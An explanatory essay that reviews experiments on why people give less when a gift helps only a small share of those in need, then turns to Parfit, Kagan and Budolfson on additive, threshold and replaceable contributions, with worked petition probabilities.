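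The comparison also depends on Rokia attracting unusually large gifts when she appears alone. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, notes that several later studies have cast doubt on whether people reliably give more to identified victims. If a single identified child doesn't attract extra donations, adding statistics has less of an effect to remove. The Rokia experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the share of victims helped affects giving, and studies without identified victims provide better evidence.

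### Feelings, beliefs and mental pictures

Slovic attributes the preference for large shares to feelings. People shown only a number of lives have no scale to judge it by, so they can't easily tell whether saving 150 people is impressive. A percentage runs from 0 to 100, so 98% feels nearly perfect. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* states the general principle that information has no meaning for people, and doesn't influence their judgement, unless it comes with some feeling.

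The airport study fits this explanation because the percentage increased support even though it slightly lowered the number saved. But people who read only that a measure will save 150 lives don't know how many others will die anyway. Those who read "98%" learn that the measure almost solves the problem, so their support might rise because of what they have learned as well as what they feel. Later experiments that Erlandsson cites have the same ambiguity, since people in them were keener to save all of 100 victims than 100 victims out of an unstated total.

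Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues favoured a more perceptual version of psychic numbing, similar to how a lamp makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still describes the value of lives with a curve on which one life counts for less in a larger tragedy.

The plane experiment can test this idea against a simple preference for large shares. In the large camp, the plane would raise the water supply either from 5% to 7% of what the patients needed or from 93% to 95%. Either way, it would save 1,500 people, or 2% of the patients. Those percentages imply that nearly 70,000 patients would still lack water in the badly supplied camp, compared with fewer than 4,000 in the well-supplied one. If people respond mainly to the number still in danger, they should value the plane much more in the well-supplied camp. Participants did rate it higher there,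 but only by 0.46 points on average, and the difference didn't depend on the size of the camp. The difference in ratings between the small and large camps was four times as big. People seem to respond strongly to the share saved and only slightly to the number still in danger.

Baron proposed that people confuse relative and absolute quantities, as a shopper might when he drives across town to save $5 on a $15 purchase but not on a $500 one. Bartels and Burnett object that many people still choose to save a larger share of a group when they can see that this saves fewer lives. People who reflect on the conflict between share and number also don't say that only the number matters.

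Small (2010) calls the preference for large shares a "sympathy bias". In *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014) tested whether sympathy explains this preference. Their 168 students read six stories in which they could help a fixed number of victims, such as 56 people out of either 60 or 560. When the total was smaller, the students were more motivated to help and thought that helping would do more good, but they felt no more sympathy for the victims. In a smaller study, 36 people compared four versions of one story. Their extra motivation was also linked to how useful they thought helping would be, and not to sympathy, distress or a sense of responsibility.

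Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015) then compared this effect with two others in *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect*. Making a victim more identifiable mainly increased sympathy, while presenting the victim as more like a member of the participant's own group mainly increased the sense of responsibility. Shrinking the reference group mainly increased the impact that people thought their help would have. Each of these increases statistically accounted for the matching rise in motivation. A further study, which used real money and showed different versions to different people, produced largely the same pattern. This pattern makes it harder to argue that participants were just giving the first explanation they thought of, because they would have had to give a different one for each effect.

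Some people have mistaken beliefs about impact. Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2017), in *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas*, asked Swedish students to choose between saving all of 30 animals at risk and saving 4% of 800, which is 32 animals. Of the 147 who chose, 89 preferred to save the 30. These 89 students gave more weight than the other 58 to the reason that resources could "be used more cost-effectively" in their chosen project, although it saved fewer animals. The two groups gave about the same weight to emotional reasons and to the satisfaction they expected from helping.

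These results are strong evidence against the sympathy explanation but weaker evidence against Slovic's, in which the good feeling is about the result rather than the victims. Someone who feels that 98% is excellent would probably also say that the measure does a lot of good, so a high rating for usefulness could simply reflect that feeling. To separate the two, researchers would need to change how a percentage feels without changing what people believe it achieves. The lack of any link with expected satisfaction is the best evidence that good feelings aren't driving the choice, but it depends on people knowing their own reasons.

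Bartels and Burnett offer a third explanation, that the response depends on how people picture the beneficiaries. Someone who pictures one large group may see that most of it is lost, while someone who pictures separate people is more likely to count how many survive. To test this, they showed 30 students animated figures representing programmes, such as one that saved 14 of 17 people and another that saved 15 of 175. The figures wandered into place separately for some students and marched in together for others, but the final pictures were identical.

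On a scale from 0 (strongly favouring the larger number) to 1 (strongly favouring the larger share), the students who saw separate movement averaged 0.34 and those who saw marching averaged 0.56. In a second experiment, 50 students judged which programme people were morally obliged to choose, and their answers also leaned towards the larger number after separate movement and the larger share after marching. The numbers and shares were the same in both versions, so neither confusion about quantities nor diminishing sensitivity to large numbers easily explains the difference.

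The samples were very small, though, and both results could fairly easily fail to replicate (p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03). Bartels and Burnett also didn't measure sympathy or perceived usefulness, so the experiments don't show why the movement mattered. Figures that arrive one by one may attract more sympathy, and Bartels and Burnett accept that their explanation and the emotional one could both be right. Picturing a group could equally well draw attention to the share being helped, which then makes the help look useless. On present evidence, a mistaken belief about impact is the best-supported part of the explanation, but the cause of that belief is less clear.

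### Seeing one project, or both

Erlandsson's 2021 paper contains the largest of these tests. It reports ten studies of seven influences on helping, with 9,187 participants in all. Two of the studies tested proportion dominance, and 1,650 of their participants passed the attention checks. They read about medical projects that cost $100,000 and raised each patient's chance of survival from 20% to 80%.

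Some participants saw one project and rated how attractive it was. Others rated two projects side by side and divided a budget between them, and still others had to choose one of the two. In half of the comparisons, one project would treat six out of six patients and the other six out of 100. In the rest, the project with the high share would treat only four patients, out of four in one study and out of five in the other. This made it the worse project, with 2.4 expected extra survivors instead of 3.6.

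The table gives the results, with the high-share project first in each pair.

| Patients treated | Rating when seen alone (0–100) | Rating side by side (0–100) | Division of budget (%) | Chose the high share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6, or 6 of 100 (first study) | 79 and 44 | 80 and 57 | 68 and 32 | 84% |
| 6 of 6, or 6 of 100 (second study) | 78 and 50 | 83 and 54 | 66 and 34 | 77% |
| 4 of 4, or 6 of 100 (first study) | 73 and 44 | 80 and 63 | 54 and 46 | 46% |
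| 4 of 5, or 6 of 100 (second study) | 74 and 50 | 70 and 58 | 51 and 49 | 38% |

When each person saw only one of two projects that both treated six patients, the ratings differed by about 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations. In the largest experiment with named children, seeing six who could not be helped lowered warm glow by about 0.24. The measures differ, and the contrast between 100% and 6% is extreme, but proportion dominance is clearly the more robust finding. Among the seven influences Erlandsson tested, it stood out most when people saw only one project.

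Erlandsson argues that this happens because people can judge a share on its own but need a comparison to judge a number. Seeing both projects helped people notice the difference in numbers. They still rated the worse project higher, but they divided the budget about equally. When 129 people had to choose between the projects, more than half chose to treat six patients, but 55 chose to treat four. In the formula above, those 55 people gave the share a weight of at least 0.14 to 0.16.

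The project that treated four of five patients also bears on pseudo-inefficacy, because it left exactly one patient without help. People who saw it alone gave it 74, and people in the other study who saw the project that treated four of four alone gave it 73. When people rated two projects side by side, treating four of five scored ten points lower than treating four of four, but the project with 100 patients also scored six points lower in that study. Comparing two separate studies is risky, and neither asked about warm glow. Still, these ratings give little sign that one anonymous patient who can't be helped makes helping the others much less appealing.

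Participants in both studies were English-speaking workers on an online platform who made hypothetical choices. The project that helped a higher share of patients treated only two fewer patients than the other, so the studies don't show how many people would still choose the higher share if it meant treating four patients instead of 60.

### When a preference for large shares is reasonable

If two projects save the same number of people, choosing the one that helps a larger share loses no lives. The 84% and 77% of people in the table who did so were using the share to break a tie. The preference becomes an error when it leads people to save fewer lives, or to turn down a worthwhile project because the total need is so large.

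A large remaining need can be a reason to doubt that aid will save lives. Water intended for 4,500 people in a camp of 250,000 might be spread so thinly that it saves nobody. Desperate people might fight over it, or patients who recover might catch cholera again from their neighbours. A donor who expects any of this is predicting how many people will survive, and may be right.

When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked the 54 students in their first study to explain their preferences, only one mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of those used it as a reason to help the larger camp. But people don't always report their reasons, so the second experiment is a better test of this objection. Its participants read that aid workers would give the water to designated patients. If they were still worried about riots or reinfection, they should have been least worried about the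 camps where nearly everyone would have clean water. Yet they rated the plane lower for the large camp than for the small one, and the gap was as big when the plane would bring the large camp's supply to 95% of its need as when it would bring it to 7%. Based on the printed averages, the plane scored roughly 4.8 in the large camp with 95% of the need met and 6.2 in the small camp with only half of the need met, although people who feared chaos should have rated it higher in the large camp.

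That experiment has its own weakness, because many students didn't accept its main premise. Despite the instructions, 17% thought the plane would save substantially more people in small camps, and 23% thought it would save substantially more in large ones. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues left the 17% out of their analysis, which was cautious, since those students had a good reason to prefer small camps.

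In his 2021 studies, Erlandsson made dilution less plausible by stating the cost, the number of patients treated and the improvement in each patient's chances, and he excluded people who couldn't repeat these facts. A participant could still suspect that a clinic with 100 patients and money for six would treat them badly. The experiment with animated figures avoids this problem, because the remaining need is the same whether the figures march or wander. The airport study avoids it too, because a measure that saves 98% of those at risk leaves hardly anyone else who needs help. The Rokia experiment doesn't rule out dilution, because although the letter said that the money would go to her and improve her life, the published results don't show whether donors who had just read about millions of hungry people still believed it.

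With animals, the share saved may matter as well as the number. Saving all of 30 otters might preserve a local population, whereas 32 survivors out of 800 might be too scattered to breed. Participants in Bartels's 2006 study seem to have had some sense of this, because they agreed more strongly that one should save the greatest number when the lives at stake were human than when they were those of animals such as sea otters. The Swedish students who chose the 30 animals may therefore have been less confused than they seem, although few would have called that choice a matter of cost-effectiveness.

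Outside an experiment, nobody guarantees that aid will save 4,500 lives. The size of the unmet need is then a clue to how much the aid will achieve, but a large need can mean that it will achieve either less or more. A shipment of water may make no noticeable difference in a vast camp. A few chlorine tablets may also save the most lives there, because so few people have had any help.

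## Real donations and attempts to remove the feeling

Hardly anyone in the experiments on pseudo-inefficacy gave away money they already had. Mayorga's 605 participants pledged part of a $100 prize that only one of them would win, so the average pledge of $47 had an expected cost of about eight cents. The study by Small and colleagues was closer to ordinary charity because participants had earned $5 and had it in hand when they were asked to donate.

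People may behave differently when more is at stake. Mayorga describes an experiment by Imas (2014) in which people did a hand-squeezing task to earn money for themselves or for others. They worked harder for others than for themselves when the payment was small, but not when it was large.

Warm glow also only roughly predicts how much people give. Among Mayorga's participants, the correlation between expected warm glow and the amount pledged was 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even if warm glow caused all of that correlation, the drop of nearly eight points in the largest experiment with named children would take only about $3 off a $47 pledge. Guilt about not giving was more closely related to pledges (0.44). A donor could plausibly feel guiltier as well as sadder about children she can't help, so she might expect less pleasure from giving and still give as much. Mayorga also cites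 a study by Ferguson and Flynn (2016) in which people felt more warm glow but gave less when the alternative to donating was taking money rather than just not donating.

### After the photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, news media around the world showed pictures of Alan (or Aylan) Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned when his family tried to cross from Turkey to the Greek island of Kos. The Swedish Red Cross had been receiving about 70,000 kronor a day for Syrian refugees. According to Västfjäll, who published the figures with Slovic and others in 2017, it received 4 million kronor on 3 September. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* puts the increase in daily donations at 55-fold. Within a month, internet searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan" had fallen sharply, and donations returned to their earlier level.

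These people were giving their own money, and the increase was enormous. The war's death toll had been rising since 2011 without producing this response, which came only when donors were moved by one child. But the record doesn't show that a sense of futility had been holding donors back. If the number of Syrians whom a Swedish donor couldn't help discouraged people, it should have discouraged them throughout, because it was about the same on 1 September, on 3 September and when donations fell.

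Attention explains the rise and fall more simply. The photograph made people think about refugees, and then news coverage shifted to other subjects. Some of the fall may not reflect less compassion, since someone who gives 500 kronor on Thursday has no particular reason to give again on Friday. That single day also brought in as much money as 57 days at the old rate.

Nobody could help Kurdi himself. If sadness about a child who can't be saved always made people less willing to help others, his photograph should have reduced donations, but it didn't. This is not a direct test of pseudo-inefficacy, because nobody compared donors who saw him with donors who saw only living refugees. It does fit the earlier experiments, in which the motivated participants said that distress over children out of reach made them want to help. *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Genevsky,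 Västfjäll and colleagues, 2013) found that photographs attracted larger donations than silhouettes and linked the difference to positive arousal. The response to Kurdi's photograph fits that finding less well, because few people can have felt anything positive on seeing a drowned boy.

The response also lasted longer in some places than in the Red Cross accounts. *When neoliberals become activists* cites research showing that people who tweeted about Kurdi's death were more likely to express solidarity on social media ten weeks later. Canada resettled some 40,000 Syrian refugees over about two years, and *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* recounts a survey by Macklin and colleagues in which 83% of private refugee sponsors said that his death had influenced them at least somewhat. Those are the people most likely to have stayed interested, so the figures don't show how most of the public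 reacted. But the photograph seems to have moved some people to sponsor a family, which takes far more effort than sending money.

### One victim or many

Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 participants. As the number of victims grew, people were less willing to help and gave less help. They also expected helping to feel less good and have less impact. Empathic concern, meaning feeling for the victims, did not fall significantly. Expected good feelings and perceived impact accounted for more of the drop in helping than empathic concern did.

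This gives some support to both of the main explanations of pseudo-inefficacy, since expected good feeling is roughly warm glow and perceived impact is a belief about efficacy. It is also consistent with the finding that perceived usefulness, rather than sympathy, accounts for people's preference for helping large shares. But compassion fade is a different effect. In a typical experiment, the donor can help either one child or all eight, so no child is out of reach. Donors who believe their gift will achieve less for eight children may be partly right, because ten dollars split among eight buys each child an eighth as much.

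A statistical link also can't show that low expectations came before the decision not to give, because someone who has decided to keep her money may then say that it wouldn't have done much good. The samples averaged only about 140 people, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. If researchers tended to publish those studies, combining them would preserve the exaggeration.

Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, argue from two experiments that the number of victims and the presence of an identified victim affect donations through different psychological processes. Donors are moved by feelings about themselves and feelings about the victim, and the researchers relate these feelings to judgements of impact and to mental images. If they are right, a charity could convince people that a gift works without making them feel closer to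 the person who receives it, or the reverse.

### Changing the stated need or the stated impact

A large need doesn't always put people off. In *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations*, Zagefka (2021) notes that disasters causing widespread damage, such as the Asian tsunami of 2004, seem to attract more donations than smaller ones. She argues that people infer greater suffering from greater damage and give in response to that suffering. In her studies, which included appeals for Syrian refugees and victims of severe weather in Africa, British participants responded better when an appeal stressed harm to people instead of material damage. Information about scale may therefore raise donations if it makes the suffering more vivid, but reduce them if it makes the gift look useless.

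The effect seems to depend on whom the appeal describes. In an experiment about the refugee crisis, Erlandsson, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016) found that statistics about the scope of the problem reduced help for one identified victim but not for many unidentified ones. This matches the experiments with Rokia, where the figures for Africa reduced gifts to a named girl. It counts against the idea that big numbers discourage giving in general. The statistics may just reduce the extra sympathy people feel for a single identified victim.

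Charities can also describe more concretely what a gift does, without changing how they present the need. In experiments by Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines (2013), people gave more to a charity when they read tangible details of its work, and the increase was linked to a stronger belief that their money would have an impact. This supports the ordinary explanation that donors hold back when they can't tell whether help works, so tangible details address doubts about efficacy more than sadness about people the donation can't reach.

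A nearby goal might help for a similar reason. If a village has raised nine-tenths of the cost of a well, a small gift covers a large share of what remains, and people like covering a large share. But that gift is also more likely to complete the well than one made at the start, so a donor who gives because the goal is near may be reasoning correctly. An increase in donations near the end of a campaign therefore wouldn't show that the charity had removed a bias.

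Donors don't necessarily direct their money to where it will have more effect. Null (2011), whose work Mayorga reviews, offered people matching funds that varied between charities. Many still spread their money over several charities in small gifts, even when this meant giving up as much as 25% in matching. Mayorga takes this as a sign that giving can produce a warm glow that doesn't grow much when the gift does more good, though some donors may have thought it fairer to share the money out. If warm glow does work this way, a small impact shouldn't reduce it much either, which doesn't fit well with the theory that donors lose their warm glow because their help seems ineffective.

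### Telling donors that the feeling is irrelevant

The most direct remedy is to tell people where their bad feelings come from. Västfjäll and colleagues took the idea from a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, who found that moods caused by the weather affected how people rated their lives as a whole. The effect disappeared when Schwarz and Clore drew attention to the weather. By analogy, a donor who realises that her sadness comes from the six children she can't help might stop letting it reduce her willingness to help Ofelo.

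Västfjäll later listed this as one of three remedies that reduced pseudo-inefficacy, along with asking people to consider the decision morally and helping them to reason analytically. He calls the finding one of his project's most important results and attributes it to a follow-up study with Slovic, published in 2020. That publication, *A psychological perspective on charitable giving and monetary donations*, is a book chapter presented as a selective review. Västfjäll's report gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and doesn't state whether people gave more or only reported more warm glow.

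If telling people that their feelings are irrelevant works, that would support the view that they mistake sadness about some children for information about helping another. It would also count against an explanation based on beliefs about impact, because the reminder adds no information about what the gift achieves. Giving people moral reasons would reveal less, because someone who thinks about the drowning child within her reach might give more out of duty while feeling as sad as before. Researchers would therefore need to measure both warm glow and donations. If donations rose and warm glow didn't, the moral argument would have led people to give despite the feeling.

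Participants can also easily guess from all three remedies which answer the researcher considers right. A person who reads that the other children should make no difference might well raise her rating out of politeness. A real donation to a different charity some time later would be much better evidence that she had changed her mind.

### Asking donors to think

Mayorga tested the analytical remedy with money, though only with pledges from the $100 prize. Before deciding, one group rated how much considerations such as the starving baby's need and the war in Yemen should influence them. Those in this group who had also read about children who often couldn't receive aid rated that information too. A second group spent 30 seconds thinking about the decision without guidance, and a third went straight to the questions.

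The guided exercise made little difference. People who did it pledged $46.84 on average, compared with $46.06 for those who did no exercise. They expected about the same warm glow (58.5 and 60.2) and didn't think their donation would help more. Among people who had read about the unreachable children, the guided group pledged $52.10 and the group without an exercise pledged $46.76, but chance could easily produce that gap. The study couldn't show much about whether the exercise counters pseudo-inefficacy, because reading about the unreachable children hadn't reduced donations.

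In the exercise, people rated how much the information about the children out of reach should influence them at 3.87 out of 5, slightly above the war and famine (3.75) and below the baby's need (4.17). Mayorga had expected them to recognise these children as irrelevant once they thought about it. Perhaps they took the information as a sign of how serious the crisis was, which would be a reason to give more. Whatever they meant, a reminder that the other children are irrelevant would have contradicted their considered opinion.

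Mayorga's experiment on blood donation had a more encouraging result. The guided exercise increased people's confidence that they could give blood, and this was linked to stronger intentions to donate and, indirectly, to actual donations. The result supports helping people who doubt that they can face the needle, but that doubt is a different problem from sadness about patients they can't help.

Two other experiments suggest that analysis can remove a bias, but with a drawback. In a journal article also called *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) studied the singularity effect in 245 Israeli students and 655 people in Sweden, most of them students. Participants saw either one child with cancer or eight, and decided how much of a raffle prize to donate towards treatment if they won it. Some first read an instruction to rely only on rational considerations.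 Others rated how much four considerations should matter, including their empathy and the number of children in need. Both prompts produced similar donations, so the table combines them.

| Average donation | One child, no prompt | One child, prompt | Eight children, no prompt | Eight children, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel (maximum 100 shekels) | 65.0 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| Sweden (maximum 250 kronor) | 130.5 | 111.4 | 121.4 | 132.5 |

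In Israel, prompting people to deliberate reduced donations to the single child by 28%, and the increase for the group of eight was not statistically significant. In Sweden, neither amount changed significantly, but the prompts reduced the share of people willing to give to the single child from 78% to 68%. Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation removes the bias by making people less generous to one child, as in the experiments by Small and colleagues, and that it lowers the overall willingness to help.

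The data don't fully support the second part of that conclusion. Averaged over the two kinds of appeal, donations in Israel were about 52 shekels without a prompt to think and 49 with one, and donations in Sweden were about 126 and 122 kronor. The prompt had no significant overall effect in either country. It may have shifted giving from the single child to the group of eight without changing the total much, which is roughly what someone trying to correct the bias would want, though a charity that depends on pictures of single children would still lose donations.

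These experiments support the view that the extra generosity towards one child depends on a quick emotional response. They don't show how analysis would affect pseudo-inefficacy, since all eight children were eligible for help. The guided version may also encourage drop-in-the-bucket thinking, because one of its four considerations was the scope of the problem. Asking people to consider what their gift achieves would be a fairer test.

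The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Exploring the role of emotions in decision making*, a profile of Västfjäll, reports that nudges and similar interventions have worked less well than researchers once imagined. He points out that the same change can persuade one person, irritate another and leave a third indifferent. Such mixed reactions seem especially likely here, because about as many people said the children they couldn't reach motivated them as said those children put them off. A message that comforts the people who were put off could take away the others' reason to give.

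### Leaving the wider need out

Västfjäll and colleagues suggest in their 2014 manuscript that charities could avoid the problem by deleting or playing down references to people they can't help, such as the figure of 3 million people in need. They compare this to changing a pattern of runway lights that had created an illusion and made pilots land short. Changing the lights worked better than expecting pilots to see through the illusion.

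If this raised donations, we still wouldn't know why, because such a figure may put donors off in several ways. It also might not raise them. Mayorga's participants pledged as much after reading that countless more children were at risk, and evidence from large disasters suggests that scale can attract money. The proposal is most promising for appeals about one named child.

The runway comparison is also flawed because the lights misled pilots about where the ground was, while the 3 million people really are in need. The figure may be irrelevant to a donor who has already decided to give $20 to feed Ofelo. But most donors are also choosing between causes, and they need to know how many people a problem affects and whether the charity can use more money. People already respond more readily to sudden crises than to chronic ones with more victims, and appeals that hide the numbers would make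 that harder to correct.

Västfjäll recognises that others could use research like his to manipulate people, and says his aim is the opposite. One reasonable check is whether donors would still be content with their gift after learning what the appeal left out. A donor who fed one child probably would be, even after hearing about the millions of others. She would have more reason to complain if the picture had led her to think her $20 had nearly solved the problem, or if she would have preferred to support a different charity.

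An appeal can put the scale of the need after a plain account of what the gift will buy. Donors would still get all the information, but they could judge the gift before comparing it with the famine. This order would work poorly for a foundation or a government. An official choosing between emergency food and a programme to prevent the next famine needs the full figure of 3 million people at the start, because the size of the problem may determine which is worth paying for.

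## When a small contribution really makes no difference

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that when millions of people are making choices, one person's choice often has almost no effect. He doesn't extend that conclusion to charity, because a gift that can't solve the world's problems may still save a particular person's life.

Charity to separate people is the easy case because each gift has its own effect. The six other children are ill whether a donor feeds Ofelo or keeps her money, so the effect of her gift is the difference it makes to Ofelo.

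The second child in the pond, too far out to reach, also cancels out of the decision, because she drowns whether or not the rescuer wades in for the near child. Västfjäll and colleagues pair the pond with a story they attribute to the American writer Loren Eiseley. A writer walking on a beach at dawn meets a man throwing stranded starfish back into the sea before the sun dries them out. The writer calls him foolish, because there are thousands of starfish on miles of beach and one man could never make a difference. The man throws another and replies that it makes a difference for that one. The writer then spends the morning throwing starfish too.

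Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that the lessons of both stories might counter pseudo-inefficacy, though they hadn't tested either. The stories show that saving a victim within reach is worth just as much when others are beyond reach. The rescuer may still not have found the best way to help, since the man on the beach might save more starfish by fetching a dozen friends with buckets.

They also assume that one throw saves one starfish. If the only way to save any of them were to dig a channel to the sea before noon, and this took 50 people, a man digging alone would save none. Work on nuclear war, climate change or AI risk is often more like digging the channel than throwing starfish.

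### Three ways that contributions combine

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert, suffering agonising thirst, and a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which may be too little for him to notice.

The benefits here are additive, meaning that each pint adds the same amount of water however many other people contribute. If a contribution gives a benefit *b* to each of *m* people, its effect *E* is

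*E* = *m* × *b*

For one pint of water, this is 1,000 × 1/1,000, or one pint. The gift seems useless compared with one man's thirst and tiny compared with a full cart, but the donor has still given a pint of water to people who need it.

With a threshold good, most contributions change nothing and a few change everything. Let *B* be the total benefit of reaching the threshold and *p* the chance that a contribution is pivotal, which happens when the other contributions fall exactly one short. The expected effect, meaning the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is, is

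*E* = *p* × *B*

A contribution can be wasted because too few others join in or because more than enough do.

An action is replaceable if somebody else would otherwise do the same thing. If *r* is the chance of that, and *B* is now the benefit of the action, the expected effect is

*E* = (1 − *r*) × *B*

Parfit illustrates this with a hundred miners trapped by rising floodwater. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If a fifth person is certain to take your place on the platform, you should save the ten, because otherwise they die needlessly. If the fifth person will turn up only with probability *r*, joining the rescue saves (1 − *r*) × 100 miners on average, so you should join when *r* is below 0.9.

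In another version, there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you divided the credit equally among the four rescuers, you would count only 25 of the miners as your own achievement and go to save the fifty, and all hundred miners would die.

A company that says its rivals will build a dangerous AI system anyway is in effect claiming that *r* is close to 1. The formula assumes that the substitute does exactly the same thing. If the substitute acts later or less effectively, the original choice still makes that much difference.

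Real problems often mix these structures. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) points out that early contributions may each do the same amount of good, later ones less, and those beyond some limit none. For example, once the water cart is full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow down the drain.

### From one chance in 50,000 to one in 13 billion

To see how much the distance from a threshold matters, suppose that a safety measure will become law if a million people sign a petition, and that it will save 10,000 lives. The number of signatures is uncertain, but it roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20,000. One more signature is pivotal only if exactly 999,999 other people sign. The chance of this is approximately

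*p* = *e*^(−*z*²/2) / (*σ* × √(2π))

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *z* is the number of standard deviations between the expected total and the threshold.

| Expected signatures | Standard deviations short | Chance of being pivotal | Expected lives saved by one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| 980,000 | 1 | 1 in 83,000 | 0.12 |
| 960,000 | 2 | 1 in 370,000 | 0.03 |
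| 940,000 | 3 | 1 in 4.5 million | 0.002 |
| 900,000 | 5 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.0000007 |

In the top row, someone who thinks "I'm only one in a million, so why bother?" is making a mistake, because her signature saves a fifth of a life on average, which is a lot for a few minutes' work. In the bottom row, the same thought leads to the right conclusion, because almost anything else she does with those minutes will do more good.

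Sharing the credit equally would give each of a million signers 0.01 lives in every row, which is 20 times too little in the top row and more than 13,000 times too much in the bottom row.

The figure of 1 in 13 billion also requires great confidence in the forecast. If there is a 1% chance that the forecast is wrong and the petition is close to the threshold, the chance of being pivotal rises to about 1 in 5 million, which is still small but nearly 2,700 times as large. People who call a cause hopeless rarely have forecasts good enough to justify the smaller number, but even a 1 in 5 million chance may be too small to justify months of work.

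An organisation could have a much better chance of making the difference than one person. If it expects 900,000 signatures without its help and can bring in 10,000 more, its chance is about 1 in 320,000. If it can bring in 100,000, its chance is about 1 in 2. A campaign can therefore be well worth the effort for a large union or church even when it is futile for one person to sign alone.

### Why small chances can matter

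In a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit includes dividing the credit equally as one of the mistakes. Another is judging each act only by its own effects, when several acts may together do harm that none does alone. The other three are ignoring very small chances, very small effects and effects too small to notice.

Parfit uses voting as his example of a small chance. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large and closely fought state has about one chance in 100 million of deciding an American presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans then, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the benefit that the average American would get from that candidate's victory. A person who cares about everyone equally therefore has reason to vote if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

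Parfit also considers engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If each of many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors, the engineers take that risk so often that a catastrophe will come fairly soon.

His argument about unnoticeable effects is more controversial. He imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button once. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice, but together the torturers cause agony. In 1984, Parfit believed that each torturer harms the victims slightly. But because many people deny that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, he thought it safer to say that each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes great suffering.

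By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. He now imagined a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a day when the machines are already halfway up. He argued that it can't matter whether other torturers or a flash of lightning put them there, because the nephew's press has the same effect on the victims either way. He concluded that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, because the effects of a single act can explain why it is wrong.

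In the draft, Parfit also imagines that, instead of using the cart, each person carries a pint into the desert and gives it to one wounded man. The total benefit would be the same, so he thinks the reason to help is equally strong, even though helping one man feels more worthwhile. He gives the example of donors who would rather sponsor one child than support Oxfam, which he considers more efficient. He suggests imagining a scattered benefit or harm as if it all fell on one person.

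This advice works well for additive benefits, where the feeling that a gift is too small is misleading. It doesn't work by itself for a threshold good, because we have to know how likely a gift is to be pivotal before we know how much benefit to imagine.

### Chickens, T-shirts and slack

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, against the charge that it excuses anyone whose own act seems to change nothing. He tries to show that considering an act's expected effects solves most such problems.

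His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher might order a crate of 25 birds after every 25 sales, rather than replacing each bird as he sells it. If 67 people buy chickens that day, he orders two crates, and any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the order. If exactly 75 people buy chickens, any one of them could have prevented the third crate by staying at home. A shopper who has no idea how many others will buy chickens has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds, so her expected effect is one bird.

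This also applies to charities, which often buy food by the lorryload. A $20 gift may change nothing until enough other gifts arrive to fill another lorry, but its expected effect can still be $20 worth of food.

Kagan goes further and denies that cases like the thousand torturers are possible, in which no single step is noticeable but all of them together cause agony. Suppose that after each step someone asks the victim whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change somewhere, and Kagan concludes that he must notice a difference at that step. However, a person may answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed, so a new answer doesn't prove that the last step felt different. Perhaps each step makes "yes" a little more likely, in which case each would have a small expected effect without there being a clear threshold.

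Budolfson objects that we usually know too much about a system to treat every total as equally likely. He imagines Richard, who sells cheap paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if customers bought more than 18,000, and one more customer has almost no chance of pushing sales past that threshold. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt on how many Richard prints is therefore close to zero, far below one extra T-shirt.

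Richard's customers are in the bottom row of the petition table. Budolfson thinks that people who buy meat or switch off their lights are often in a similar position. Shops throw away some meat, and a power station can't detect the saving from one house. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get. He argues that the size of this slack matters less than its reliability, just as a reliable lead in a large election makes one vote almost certain not to decide the result.

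Kagan had already accepted part of this. He wrote that if a perfectly reliable informant told a shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens, her purchase would not harm any birds. The disagreement is largely about how much people know. Budolfson is clearly right that equal chances can't be assumed for every system. But his examples from farming describe how producers make decisions and don't measure how output changes when sales fall. Slack can also shrink over time. A supermarket that always throws away 5% of its meat will still order less if its average sales fall, so waste on any given day doesn't show that purchases have no effect over several years.

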